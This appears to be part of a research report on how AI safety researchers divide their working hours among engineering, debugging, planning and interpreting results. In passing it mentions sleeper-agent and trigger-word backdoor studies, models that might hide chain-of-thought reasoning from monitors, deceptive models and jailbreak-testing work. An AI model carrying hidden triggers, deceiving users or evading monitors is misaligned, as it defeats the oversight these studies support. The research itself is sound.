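| Step | Median time | Mean time |
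|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the bug | 0.5 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Locating it | 1.0 hour | 4.4 hours |
| Fixing it | 1.0 hour | 2.1 hours |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a few bugs took a very long time to fix. A researcher who records her time for one week could therefore find that debugging took 10% or 60% of it, depending on whether such a bug turned up.

### Why machine-learning code takes so long to debug

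Fixing a bug is usually the smaller part of debugging. In the survey, reproducing and locating the bug took 78% of the total time, calculated from the means. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) divides the process into reproducing the fault, building a mental model of the code, developing a fix and checking that it works. Building the mental model is most of the work. Professional developers try to keep this step short by learning just enough about the code to fix the bug.

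Fixing a bug without checking the rest of the code is riskier in research than in ordinary software development. A developer who repairs a broken button can stop once the button works, but a researcher's conclusion depends on all of the experiment's code, so after fixing one fault she still has to know whether the rest measures what she thinks it does.

Bugs in machine-learning code are also easy to miss. Most of the code passes large arrays of numbers from one step to the next, and a step will usually accept any array of the right shape. If statements have the wrong "true" and "false" labels, a probe still trains on them and produces an accuracy score. The program finishes without an error message, and the only sign of the bug is a score that may not be surprising.

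The interviewee who expected to save only hours or days told Owen that help with bugs that raise no error would be "infinitely more useful" than help with ones that do. They described getting results they could see were mathematically wrong, although nothing in the code had failed. Two other interviewees agreed that explicit errors are probably easier to debug. Gu and colleagues point out that a badly specified statistical model can also run without any error message, though in their experience many bugs do produce one, and analysts mostly rely on those messages to find them.

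In the survey of programmers, however, bugs that made a program behave incorrectly took an average of 4.4 hours to reproduce, locate and fix, while bugs that made it crash took 20.7 hours. So the lack of a crash doesn't make a bug slow to fix in ordinary software. Six of the 17 crashes came from memory faults, which are notoriously hard to trace, and that probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that somebody usually knows what ordinary software should do. If an invoice shows the wrong total, the customer can add up the items. A researcher often runs an experiment because she doesn't know what the answer should be, so she has nothing to compare the output with.

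A researcher who doesn't know what result her code should produce can test it on a case where she does. One of Owen's interviewees described doing this when a saved model failed to load properly from an external library. The interviewee first ran everything on a single machine, without splitting the work across processors, to check whether the model trained as expected, then tried an architecture known to work and added the other parts back one at a time. Each step required its own run. Another interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for something as complex as UL2, a method of training language models.

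Perez preferred to modify existing code for a related reason. When a working program breaks after a change, the change is the most likely cause, whereas a method written from scratch could fail because of a bug anywhere in the code or because the idea itself is wrong.

When Owen asked about agents that implement a method from a paper, one interviewee raised the problem of interpreting failure. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher has to decide whether the architecture doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. The same doubt applies to code she wrote herself. Repairing a website involves no real equivalent of this problem.

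Bugs can also produce results that look like discoveries. For example, a researcher testing whether a model lies to its user might write a script that counts a lie only if the reply begins with the exact word "Yes". If the model puts the word in bold, the script may count every lie as an honest answer, making the model appear perfectly truthful. Similarly, if near-copies of a probe's training statements end up in its test set, the probe will score very well for a reason unrelated to truth. Researchers are more likely to look for a bug when a result disappoints them, so mistakes like these can go unnoticed for a long time.

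A calculation with invented rates shows why it is worth spending hours checking a result that looks good. Suppose 100 projects each test a surprising hypothesis. Ten of the hypotheses are true and produce the predicted pattern, and a silent bug produces the same pattern in a fifth of the other 90 projects. The researchers then see 28 apparent discoveries, of which 18 (64%) are bugs. If careful checking reduces the rate of such bugs from a fifth to one in fifty, about two false discoveries remain alongside the ten real ones. False discoveries outnumber real ones whenever bugs of this kind are more common than true hypotheses.

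## Time spent choosing experiments and interpreting results

Researchers rarely record how long they spend choosing experiments or working out what results mean, because they do much of it while doing something else. Six of the eight people Owen interviewed said that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important within a project. Their descriptions also suggested that this work is quick, at least when done separately from other tasks, but it overlaps with so much other work that the total time is unclear and could be much larger.

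In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses, and distilling the findings into a few well-supported claims. Researchers who are exploring may not know which questions to ask, so they run many quick experiments and plot the data in different ways. Nanda says that most of the work of exploration is often finding the right question, and that turning it into a precise hypothesis is often easy after that. Someone who timed only the step from question to hypothesis might conclude that forming a hypothesis takes minutes. With exploration included, it could take days, and most of that time would look like coding and plotting.

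Even when a researcher reports the hours spent on a project, it may be impossible to divide them between engineering, ideation and interpretation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that the core results of one project took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and that the write-up took "way longer". He was studying how a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the board. Another researcher had already released the model and its dataset, so Nanda didn't have to build either. The post describes confusing intermediate results and the decisions he made throughout the project, but the 20 hours cover those decisions together with the code and the plots.

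Some ways of counting research time leave out thinking. Ethan Perez, who runs safety experiments on language models at Anthropic, says in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that productive hours in empirical research are often basically the hours spent coding and running experiments. He meant this as advice about working habits, but a time diary based on it would omit time spent looking at plots. Research journals can record the thinking that screen recordings miss. In *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, for example, a safety researcher published his thoughts about his work almost daily.

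### Three kinds of judgement

Researchers have to choose a direction, choose the next experiment and judge what a result shows. In the probe project from the first section, these judgements would probably end up in different rows of a time diary:

| Judgement | Example from the probe project | Likely diary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Asking whether probes detect truth or something that correlates with it | Reading papers, meetings |
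| Choosing the next experiment | Retraining the probe on statements and their negations | Planning, coding |
| Judging a result | Deciding that the clusters by country came from a bug | Debugging, reading outputs, writing up |

The probe researcher found her direction by reading earlier papers. One of Owen's interviewees said that finding a topic matters so much because a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant. Nanda says finding one can take a long search across several areas, or no search at all if a mentor provides a problem.

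In an interview, *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Perez recalled that he used to spend a month reading and thinking about what to work on. Later he often tried an idea on a model for a day or so, wrote up the results and the motivation, and asked colleagues for comments. A time diary would therefore have recorded some of the time he spent choosing projects as engineering instead of reading.

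Researchers can't settle every choice of direction by running experiments. Perez described how his colleague Evan Hubinger took a week to think about which kinds of flawed model they should build. They had to decide what would be worth demonstrating, and they couldn't have learned that from a test run. Hubinger's week of thinking partly led to their "sleeper agents" project, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

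A commenter on the interview objected that Perez's method favours whatever seems quick and whatever other people are talking about, and so leads to projects that somebody else would probably have done anyway. Perez replied that his approach suits people who think promising research agendas already exist but too few researchers are carrying them out. He suspected that he and the commenter disagreed about whether the field is short of ideas or of execution. If it is short of ideas, a researcher who picks a project in two days may be choosing too hastily.

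Researchers choose the next experiment much more often. Perez calls execution the "vast majority of the time on a project", but his description of it includes more than engineering. He recommends running an experiment overnight, looking at the results in the morning, deciding what to run next, then implementing it. A researcher who spends half an hour every morning deciding what to run would spend about 32 hours on it over a three-month project of 65 nine-hour days, or 6% of her time.

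Perez also lists what he looks for in collaborators, with rough weights of 70% for getting ideas to work quickly and 20% for driving the direction of the project. These weights reflect how important each is to him, not how much time it takes. The 70% covers thinking as well as engineering, since it includes choosing good next steps between weekly meetings and diagnosing why something doesn't work.

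A good next experiment distinguishes between explanations that all fit the results so far. One of Owen's interviewees described setting up an experiment with two possible outcomes, each favouring a different hypothesis. Nanda tries to imagine that a hypothesis is true and asks what else he would see. The control in the probe project, a probe trained on likely and unlikely text, tests such a prediction. The researcher might think of this kind of control on the way home and then spend an afternoon coding it, but only the coding time would appear in her records.

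Judging a result can mean glancing at one number or reading for days. One of Owen's interviewees described looking through evaluation data for weak spots, such as a subtask on which a model scores only 50%, mostly because of one behaviour. Perez recommends testing an idea by first sending 10 to 100 messages to various models and revising the prompt in response to their mistakes. At a minute per reply, reading 100 replies takes less than two hours, but reading 10,000 would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. For large samples, he therefore suggests finding an automatic measure of whatever the researcher is looking for.

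Nanda considers scepticism about one's own results the mark of a good researcher and says it takes constant, active effort. He tells researchers to look for alternative explanations, compare their method with strong, simple ones and check for bugs. He doesn't say how many hours this takes. Some of it happens during the write-up, when researchers often notice gaps in their argument. Perez says writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, partly because researchers discover they need more experiments. Time recorded as writing therefore includes some interpretation.

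### Whether writing the code is part of the thinking

If researchers do much of their thinking while engineering, handing that work to a coding agent may leave them with less understanding. Two of Owen's interviewees raised this concern. The more sceptical of them, who expected an agent to save only hours or days in a long project, argued that a researcher learns what decisions new code involves by writing it. If a result later looks odd, she knows where to look because she remembers those decisions. A researcher who delegates the code is therefore less able to interpret the result.

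For example, the researcher suspected the wrong-token bug because she remembered having to choose which token to read. If an agent had written the code, she might not have known there was a choice to make. She could have concluded that the model organises statements by country and not by truth, which would have been an interesting finding if true.

Researchers write code to understand what they observe as well as to carry out a plan. The same sceptical interviewee described noticing something odd in a big model and trying to reduce it to a very simple example in a notebook. Owen classifies this as prototype engineering, but its purpose is to explain what the researcher noticed.

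Much research code is routine. Loading a model, saving files, submitting jobs and drawing a standard plot involve few decisions that affect the conclusion, so researchers lose little by delegating them. Supervisors also interpret results from code they didn't write, which they can do partly because the junior researcher who wrote it can answer questions. An AI agent can answer questions too. One of Owen's interviewees complained in 2024 that AI explanations of code were weaker than a human engineer's and less connected to the original intentions, but the models then were much older than today's.

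Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes an employee who delegates heavily and says that on good days everything seems automated, better and faster. On days when everything breaks, the employee said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This fits the argument that the loss of understanding becomes apparent only when something goes wrong, but it is one person's remark.

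A randomised experiment could test the argument that implementation is part of the thinking. Researchers would run small studies, both routine replications and new work, with a silent fault planted in the data or the model for each. The first group would write the code by hand, the second would delegate it to an agent, and the third would delegate it but receive a list of every decision the agent made. The experimenters would measure how often each group found the fault and explained the result correctly. If the argument is right, the second group should do worse than the first on the new studies but not on the replications. If the third group did as well as the first, researchers would need to know the decisions but not to write the code. Completion times alone, which METR measured in its trial of programmers, couldn't test this, because someone who misreads a result may finish sooner.

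Until somebody runs such an experiment, the argument seems most convincing for the small part of the code that determines what an experiment measures. Counting even a small part of the coding work as decisions and interpretation can change the time shares a good deal. In the invented 45-hour week from earlier, reading outputs and planning took eight hours, or 18%. If a quarter of the 12 hours of writing code and a third of the nine hours of debugging were spent on decisions and interpretation, the total rises to 14 hours, or 31%.

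### Anthropic's test of choosing the next step

One of Owen's interviewees suggested testing AI models by showing them a problem partway through a research project and asking, "What do you do now?" Anthropic has since run a test of this kind using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark.

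In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time. The sessions all came from the same three months, so the dates refer only to the models.

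Press accounts differ on what the test compared. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment 51% of the time", which sounds as if the test measured how often they agreed at difficult points in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) follows the original more closely, explaining that the humans had taken a suboptimal detour at all 129 moments.

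This selection can make one of two equally good researchers look far better than the other. If each chooses badly at one in five decision points, independently of the other, the second will have chosen well at 80% of the points where the first chose badly. In practice, the same points are often difficult for both researchers, so the advantage would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, and uses the human choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time.

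Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are. If they were one decision in ten, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's step about 24% of the time overall. Detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all decisions for the judge to prefer its step more than half the time. Both estimates assume that every decision point is either a detour or a moment with a strong human move, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview.

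The second set of moments tested whether the judge favours Claude, and the low score suggests it doesn't always. Hindsight is harder to remove, because the judge had access to the outcome of the human's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. The researcher also made her choice without knowing the outcome, and a sensible choice can turn out badly.

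The improvement from 51% to 64% is about 17 more moments out of 129, which is reasonable evidence that newer models choose better next steps in situations like these. But the test covers only the choice of the next step, and some of the problems, such as the crashing training run, were closer to debugging than to testing a hypothesis. Anthropic still thinks humans are better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

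The test doesn't measure time either, but Anthropic says it ran the test because day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions. If that is right, ideation happens in short moments throughout the day, and a diary with one entry per hour would miss most of it.

### Why a few hours can matter so much

One of Perez's projects shows how much can depend on a short period of thinking. He was paying crowd workers to write sets of questions that test whether models express undesirable aims, such as seeking power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would have language models write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a large number of working tests. On an earlier project at DeepMind, a colleague's suggestion in a conversation led to a similar change of direction, though a time diary would have listed it under meetings.

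An activity can be important even if it takes a small share of the hours, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project takes 585 hours, 20 of them (about 3%) spent choosing the question, and one question in four turns out to be worth answering. If another 20 hours of choosing raised that chance to one in three, the researcher would get about 29% more worthwhile results per hour, even though each project would take longer. Saving 20 hours of engineering on each project instead would give her less than 4% more.

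The extra 20 hours of choosing might not improve the odds at all, so spending longer isn't necessarily better. Perez has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment before trying anything, and thinks more of them should start with an experiment they could run in an hour.

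## Why the division differs between research agendas

An experiment can run in an hour in some research agendas but not in others. Neither AE Studio nor METR has published a comparison of safety researchers' hours by agenda, so most explanations of the differences are inferred from what the work requires.

One contrast does rest on reported hours, those of Alex Turner, the researcher with the six-hour coding days. He listed no coding on his theory days, which he described as an even mix of reading, writing and thinking. If that means equal thirds, reading took up a third of a theory day, compared with one hour out of eight or nine on an empirical day. Seniority and programming skill can't explain the difference, because both descriptions are of the same person. The share of his time he spent coding in any month depended on which projects he was working on.

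Other people who did little or no coding gave similar accounts in the same round of interviews, probably from 2022. John Wentworth, who works on theory, might spend a day with a notebook or at a whiteboard, trying out formulas and set-ups. He had begun explaining his mathematics to a collaborator who asked for examples and clarifications, and guessed that this made him two to five times as productive at theory. Justin Shovelain, who works on AI strategy, reported spending a day and a half to two days a week thinking, alone or with a colleague.

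### Six features that move the hours

The division of time also differs between empirical agendas, and six features of an experiment probably account for much of the difference. The last column shows how they apply to the probe project.

| Feature | Work it adds | Probe project |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Splitting data and computation across machines | Ran on one graphics processor |
| Training the model, not only querying it | Preparing training data, launching runs, checking the trained model | No training of the model itself |
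| Access to the model's internals | Saving and changing activations | Full access |
| Immature software | Working around bugs and missing documentation | Her own short script |
| Expensive runs | Planning before each run, monitoring during it | Four minutes |
| Results that a person must read | Interpretation | Automatic accuracy score, but she read the errors |

The length of a run also affects how researchers make decisions. If a run takes four minutes, it is quicker to try ten layers of a model than to work out in advance which is best. If it takes three days on a shared cluster, an afternoon of planning is short by comparison. Longer experiments therefore need more ideation per run, as well as more engineering.

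The features of a research agenda can offset each other. A researcher who only queries a model writes less code, but if no program can score the model's answers, she may spend the time she saved reading them.

### Interpretability on a small model

A newcomer to interpretability described a project that took 16 hours over two days. Its model predicted legal moves in Othello on a small board. The model had six million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a thousandth as many as LLaMA3-8B. The model and several probes already existed from an earlier project.

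Before the two days began, the newcomer had struggled with messy code and trained many probes that were of little use. The newcomer solved this by asking a narrower question, which was how the model works out which squares are empty. An existing library recorded what each part of the model wrote to its activations over 200 games. A heat map then showed one component that seemed to track whether a single square, D5, was empty.

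The plots of that component were hard to read, and the newcomer found one reason after the two days were over. The analysis had assumed that the model's initial code for the position in the game kept its meaning in later layers, but the code had no meaning by the relevant layer. The newcomer noticed this untested assumption while checking the accuracy of a different probe, and a new probe for position made the pattern visible. The discovery therefore came from interpretation, and the fix took a small amount of engineering.

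Neither the 16 hours nor the 20 hours that Nanda reported for his own Othello project is broken down by activity. The newcomer's account suggests that interpretation took a large share of the time, but this is an inference from what the newcomer chose to write about.

Small models suit this way of working because each attempt takes little time and compute. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, points out that a notebook keeps the model loaded, so someone who hits an error can correct one cell and run it again. A script would have to reload everything, which can take several minutes. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that most experiments need only a model and some compute, and that researchers can test many claims causally, for example by removing a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

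### How the software affects the hours

Access to a model's internals is only useful with software that can read them, such as NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations. According to the *nnsight* package page, users write their changes inside a block that looks like ordinary Python but describes what should happen when the model runs. They have to mark any value they want to keep after the block. In a loop over generated tokens, they also have to set an upper limit, or the code after the loop won't run.

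Models differ in their internal layout too. In the package page's examples, the layers of GPT-2 are at `transformer.h` and those of a Llama model are at `model.layers`, and some components return a single array while others return several. A researcher who moves an experiment to another model has to deal with these differences before she learns anything new. *nnterp* (2025) is meant to remove some of this work. It builds on NNsight to give different models the same interface while keeping their original code, and it adds systematic checks.

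Unusual software has also made coding agents less useful. In 2025, researchers trying to automate safety experiments found that agents consistently struggled with NNsight's blocks, even when they had working examples. The agents had no memory between sessions, so they often repeated mistakes. Their errors with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, were mostly small, such as passing an argument that a particular version didn't accept, but they seemed to misunderstand how specialised interpretability libraries worked as a whole.

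The researchers thought this was because training data contains much less code for safety libraries than for popular ones. They proposed having an agent try out a package, record its mistakes and turn them into a guide for later sessions. They made a few such guides with Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025.

It is unclear whether agents still have this problem. Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7, and NNsight's developers now offer documentation written for agents, along with add-ons that teach Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex how to use the library. This shows that the developers thought agents needed help, but not how well the help works. A fair test would give current agents the same set of NNsight tasks with and without the new documentation, and count the errors. Until somebody publishes such a test, the 2025 finding is best read as applying only to the agents of that time.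 It suggests that agents may have saved interpretability researchers less time than they saved people who worked with common libraries, at least at first.

### Interpretability on a large model

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how a team scaled a method from a tiny model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of the time. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's activations as combinations of a few features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers trained the autoencoder on saved, shuffled activations, because it could otherwise learn patterns that come only from their original order.

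Shuffling is trivial when the data fit on one graphics processor. By the time of its 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. As a quick solution, the team divided the shuffled output among several jobs, but every job had to read all of the data, so 100 jobs would read 10,000 terabytes to shuffle 100. The shuffle took hours at first, and later days.

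The replacement worked in passes. Each job read only its own part of the data, shuffled it and dealt it out into 100 files, which left many separate shuffles, each a hundredth of the size. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, the numbers work out as follows:

100 TB → 1 TB → 10 GB

The ten-gigabyte pieces fit in memory, so a third pass completes the shuffle. The three passes together read 300 terabytes. Anthropic says distributed shuffling was not a new problem and that the team adapted a method from a blog post. After that, the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

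Interpretation also required engineering. Researchers judge what a feature represents by looking at text that activates it. The team had to find such examples for millions of features in a dataset of 100 million tokens. The examples were scattered across the data, so the team added a step that regrouped the saved activations before each job read them.

Even with a good display, reading a million features at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. Researchers therefore have language models write the explanations, but someone still has to check them. In a project on automating this work, researchers read the explanations that the Delphi library produced for 50 features of a Gemma 2 model and found that 38% failed. Some described the text that activated a feature when the feature was about what the model would write next. Explanations by human experts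 with a full set of tools got lower automatic scores than Delphi's. Either the experts' explanations were worse, or the score does not measure part of what makes an explanation good. A team that relies on such a score has to spend some of the reading time it saves finding out what the score measures.

Anthropic doesn't say how many hours any of this took. The post is also a recruitment notice, so its writers had a reason to stress the engineering. But they also say the team's early papers needed relatively little of it, which supports the idea that the amount of engineering depends on the size of the model. At the time, the team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five more senior engineers. Members often switched between research and engineering, and they didn't build much infrastructure for an idea until it had shown results. The share of time spent on engineering may therefore rise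 as an agenda succeeds, even if the research question stays the same.

Researchers outside the large companies can now avoid some of this work. NNsight can send an experiment to a remote service that hosts models too large for the user's own computer, with little change to the code. *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast episode with the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen, covers the release of tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, which anyone can try in a notebook or on a website. People who use these tools can probably divide their hours much as they would with a small model, while the staff who run the services do the engineering. This only works for models that someone has made available for such study, so people who investigate a company's private models still depend on internal infrastructure. Agents could also write much of a distributed shuffle today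 because the problem is well documented, but this is also an inference.

### Behavioural evaluation through an interface

A researcher who tests a company's model through its public interface sends it text and gets text back. She can't save activations and doesn't need to run the model herself, which removes most of the engineering described so far. She still has to build test cases and work out what the answers mean.

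The time needed to build test cases can vary a great deal. Perez cut the wait from a week to a weekend by replacing crowd workers with language models. These are elapsed times, so they don't measure how many hours of work Perez himself saved.

William Saunders, then at OpenAI, described how collecting data from people changes a researcher's work. When an experiment needed answers from human contractors, he decided how to collect the data, built a small website for them to use, and monitored their work for misunderstandings. When the data already existed, he still did engineering, but it involved changing algorithms and settings to improve performance.

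Researchers have to read more transcripts when the behaviour they study is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of conversations. A researcher who reads 100 transcripts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no deception. To cut that chance to 5%, she has to read about 300, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. A program that flags suspicious transcripts can reduce the number she reads, but she still has to read some of the unflagged ones to learn what it misses.

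Some evaluations use a score instead of having researchers read the model's outputs. A test that asks a model to choose between two answers is easy to mark, while a test in which an agent works for an hour with files and email may require researchers to build a simulated office and read the results carefully. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends choosing an objective task because researchers easily fool themselves. This shifts some of the work from reading results to designing the task, and researchers still have to argue that doing well on it is informative about the problem they care about.

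An agenda's name only partly indicates what work its researchers do. *Neel Nanda*, a mentor's page from the research training programme MATS, says that projects in Nanda's interpretability stream may consist of studying a model's internals or of reading and carefully altering its written reasoning. Someone working on written reasoning would probably divide their time much as an evaluator does.

### Fine-tuning models with a known flaw

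Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. It takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, but it adds steps that researchers who only query a model can skip. In April 2026, METR reported on a fine-tuning experiment that did not involve a planted flaw. METR tested how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. This matters for safety because a model that can control its written reasoning might be able to hide something from a monitor that reads it.

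METR fine-tuned four models on small datasets and tested them on tasks unlike those in the training data. The average rate at which the models followed the instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Comparing four models before and after training takes eight rounds of testing, in addition to building the datasets and running the training. METR's summary does not report how many hours the work took.

Studying a planted flaw requires more checks. If a researcher trains a model to write unsafe code whenever it sees a trigger word, she has to confirm that it does so and otherwise behaves normally. She also needs control models that went through similar training without the flaw, because a detection method might react to any fine-tuning. Three flaws, each with a matching control and three repetitions, would take 18 training runs. A mistake in the training data could spoil all of them, so it makes sense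 to spend hours on the data before the first run.

A researcher who plants flaws in models has to prepare those models, but she then knows what a detection method should find. With an ordinary model, she often couldn't tell whether the method had missed a flaw or there was nothing to find. She can count hits and false alarms automatically, so she has less to read once the models are ready. She therefore spends more time preparing models and less time interpreting results, although nobody appears to have measured how many hours shift.

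Researchers have to judge whether a planted flaw resembles one that might arise by accident, because automatic scoring can't determine this. They make that judgment when they choose the flaw, as Hubinger did in the week he spent thinking about which flawed models to build.

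## Why the division differs with seniority and role

In many teams, one researcher chooses which flaw to plant in a model and another, who may be more junior, prepares the 18 training runs. That suggests researchers do less engineering as their careers advance, but Owen described this in two different ways when he published his interviews in 2024.

In the full report, Owen linked the fall in engineering time to senior participants' shift towards managing others. In the web summary, he still counted engineering as core to everyone's work. These statements can both be true, since a researcher who goes from 30 hours of engineering a week to 15, for example, may still call it a core part of her job.

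Eight interviews can show that some researchers give up engineering when they start to manage, but not how many do so or how many hours they give up. Owen doesn't say how many participants he counted as senior. Even if both participants who were mainly managers had cut back on engineering, that would be weak evidence about managers in general, because two managers picked at random would both have cut back 9% of the time if only 30% of all managers had. The effect of seniority is also hard to separate from that of workplace, since the participants ranged from graduate students to staff at large companies. A manager and a student might divide their time differently because they run experiments of different sizes.

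The interviews also suggest that the kind of ideation people do changes with seniority. Owen separates high-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, from the detailed planning of experiments, and found that this distinction partly matched how senior advisers and their juniors divided the work. A junior researcher who takes on an adviser's idea still has to plan the experiments.

### Moving from code to meetings

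One hypothesis is that researchers spend less time coding and more on direction, meetings and review as they become more senior. Dan Hendrycks already divided his time this way as a PhD student. When the organisation Nonlinear interviewed him in early 2022, he spent little time coding and a lot of time managing other people, which meant attending many meetings, thinking of ideas for projects, and pressing colleagues to start and finish them. He had been managing people since the third year of his undergraduate degree, and in his case the division of time depended on whether he managed others rather than on his age or job title.

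William Saunders's account of OpenAI is weaker evidence for this hypothesis. The company had meetings on three days a week and tried to avoid them on the other two. Saunders usually had only one or two on a meeting day. If each lasted an hour, they took three to six hours a week, or 7% to 13% of a 45-hour week. The timetable also wasn't specific to him, so we can infer little from it about the effect of his seniority.

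Saunders did spend some of his time on direction and review. He began the day by checking on various projects and commenting where he had useful ideas, and his meetings covered which experiments to run next and whether any code needed reorganising. But he also built data-collection tools and tuned algorithms himself. His account covers one period of his career, so it doesn't show whether he had coded more before. He told Nonlinear that he liked pure coding tasks best and enjoyed deciding which idea to pursue first less. Some senior researchers may keep coding because they prefer it.

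Alex Turner was already mentoring and managing others when he reported his six-hour coding days, so a researcher can supervise people and still write a lot of code.

### Moving from simple faults to harder ones

Another hypothesis is that researchers do different kinds of engineering as they gain experience but spend about the same share of their time on it. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, used to think he lost so much time to broken tools because he was inexperienced. He now tells people who do novel machine-learning research that "you will always spend most of your time fixing random stupid things".

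Gao thinks experience lets people do bigger things faster, but that the bigger things bring as many problems as the small ones did. A beginner might struggle to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics processors. An experienced researcher might spend the same time on a deadlock in distributed training code, where processes wait for each other and none can continue, or on a numerical fault that ruins a run halfway through. Gao makes an exception for people who settle into a niche and produce formulaic papers.

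Gao gives no record of hours. A reader with decades of experience agreed with Gao's claim about science and engineering in general, but put the share at only "a substantial fraction" of a researcher's time. Another reader said the claim wasn't true of mathematics, which fits the theory days on which Turner listed no coding.

A 2025 hiring post by Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, supports part of Gao's argument. Shah wrote that each round of an experiment took longer there than during his PhD and that libraries broke more often, mainly because the company's research used massive amounts of compute. He was defending the company's infrastructure against a claim that it was bad, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults. However, he described working conditions and didn't say how many hours he spent dealing with them himself.

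Senior researchers often don't hand these problems to an engineer, and someone in the discussion of Gao's claim explained why. Passing on all the context that a task requires takes a lot of effort, and good engineers would usually rather pursue their own ideas. A researcher may need promising results to persuade them, but she can't get those results without doing the engineering. So even some very senior researchers end up implementing their ideas themselves.

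If "most of your time" means most working hours, Gao's claim can't be true of everyone in the field. Ramana Kumar, for example, had only about half of his week left for code, reading and writing. The claim is more plausible as a share of the hours people spend on their own research. Both hypotheses can then be right, as three invented 45-hour weeks show:

| | Early career | Senior, runs own experiments | Senior, manages a team |
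|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, review and mentoring | 5 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Engineering | 24 hours | 21 hours | 9 hours |
| Other work on own research | 16 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| Engineering as a share of own research | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Engineering as a share of the week | 53% | 47% | 20% |

Researchers who keep running their own experiments have the career Gao describes, in which the faults change but the hours spent on them stay nearly the same. Those who become managers have the career Owen's senior participants described. Finding out how common each career is would require time diaries from the same researchers over several years, before and after they began to manage.

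### Research engineers and research scientists

In safety teams, there is often little difference between the people who build experiments and the people who think of them, although job titles seem to separate the two. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for a single role, whose holder could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer". The example projects include training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, building tools to test jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and contributing ideas, figures and writing to papers. Anthropic wants significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience, but only some experience of empirical AI research. It was still using the joint title in June 2026 (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026).

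Google DeepMind has separate titles for research engineers and research scientists, but they don't always mean different work. Its Loss of Control team, which monitors and restrains AI agents that might be misaligned, advertised for an engineer in April 2026 and a scientist in June. The duties in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) are nearly the same. In both jobs, the person works out how such agents could cause harm and implements technical controls. The base pay is also almost identical. The clearest difference is that the company asks for five years of engineering experience from the engineer and two from the scientist.

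Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertises for both scientists and software engineers, despite its title. The duties include researching new alignment methods and interpretability techniques, and applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. By contrast, an undated Google DeepMind advertisement for a research scientist in alignment requires a PhD or equivalent experience, and the work includes conceptual and theoretical research. A scientist in that job could spend weeks without writing code, which seems less likely in the other roles.

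Shah's team also seems to have moved away from the distinction between scientists and engineers. In 2025 it invited applications for separate scientist and engineer roles, and didn't expect engineers to have a PhD. In its 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind describes one role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. It says researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, and that it mostly cares how productive applicants are with coding agents.

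*Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a career guide to machine learning generally, calls the titles "mainly a product of bureaucracy" and says that engineers and scientists often contribute equally to papers. It mentions a candidate who chose a start-up over a large company because the start-up would call him a scientist.

None of these sources reports hours, so they can't show that engineers and scientists divide their time in the same way. But they do show that a job title is a poor basis for guessing how someone divides their time. The person's team is probably a better basis. In 2025, Shah's group included a small engineering team that supported the infrastructure for its safety researchers. Someone on that team could have the same title as a research engineer who runs her own experiments, but would presumably spend far less time interpreting results.

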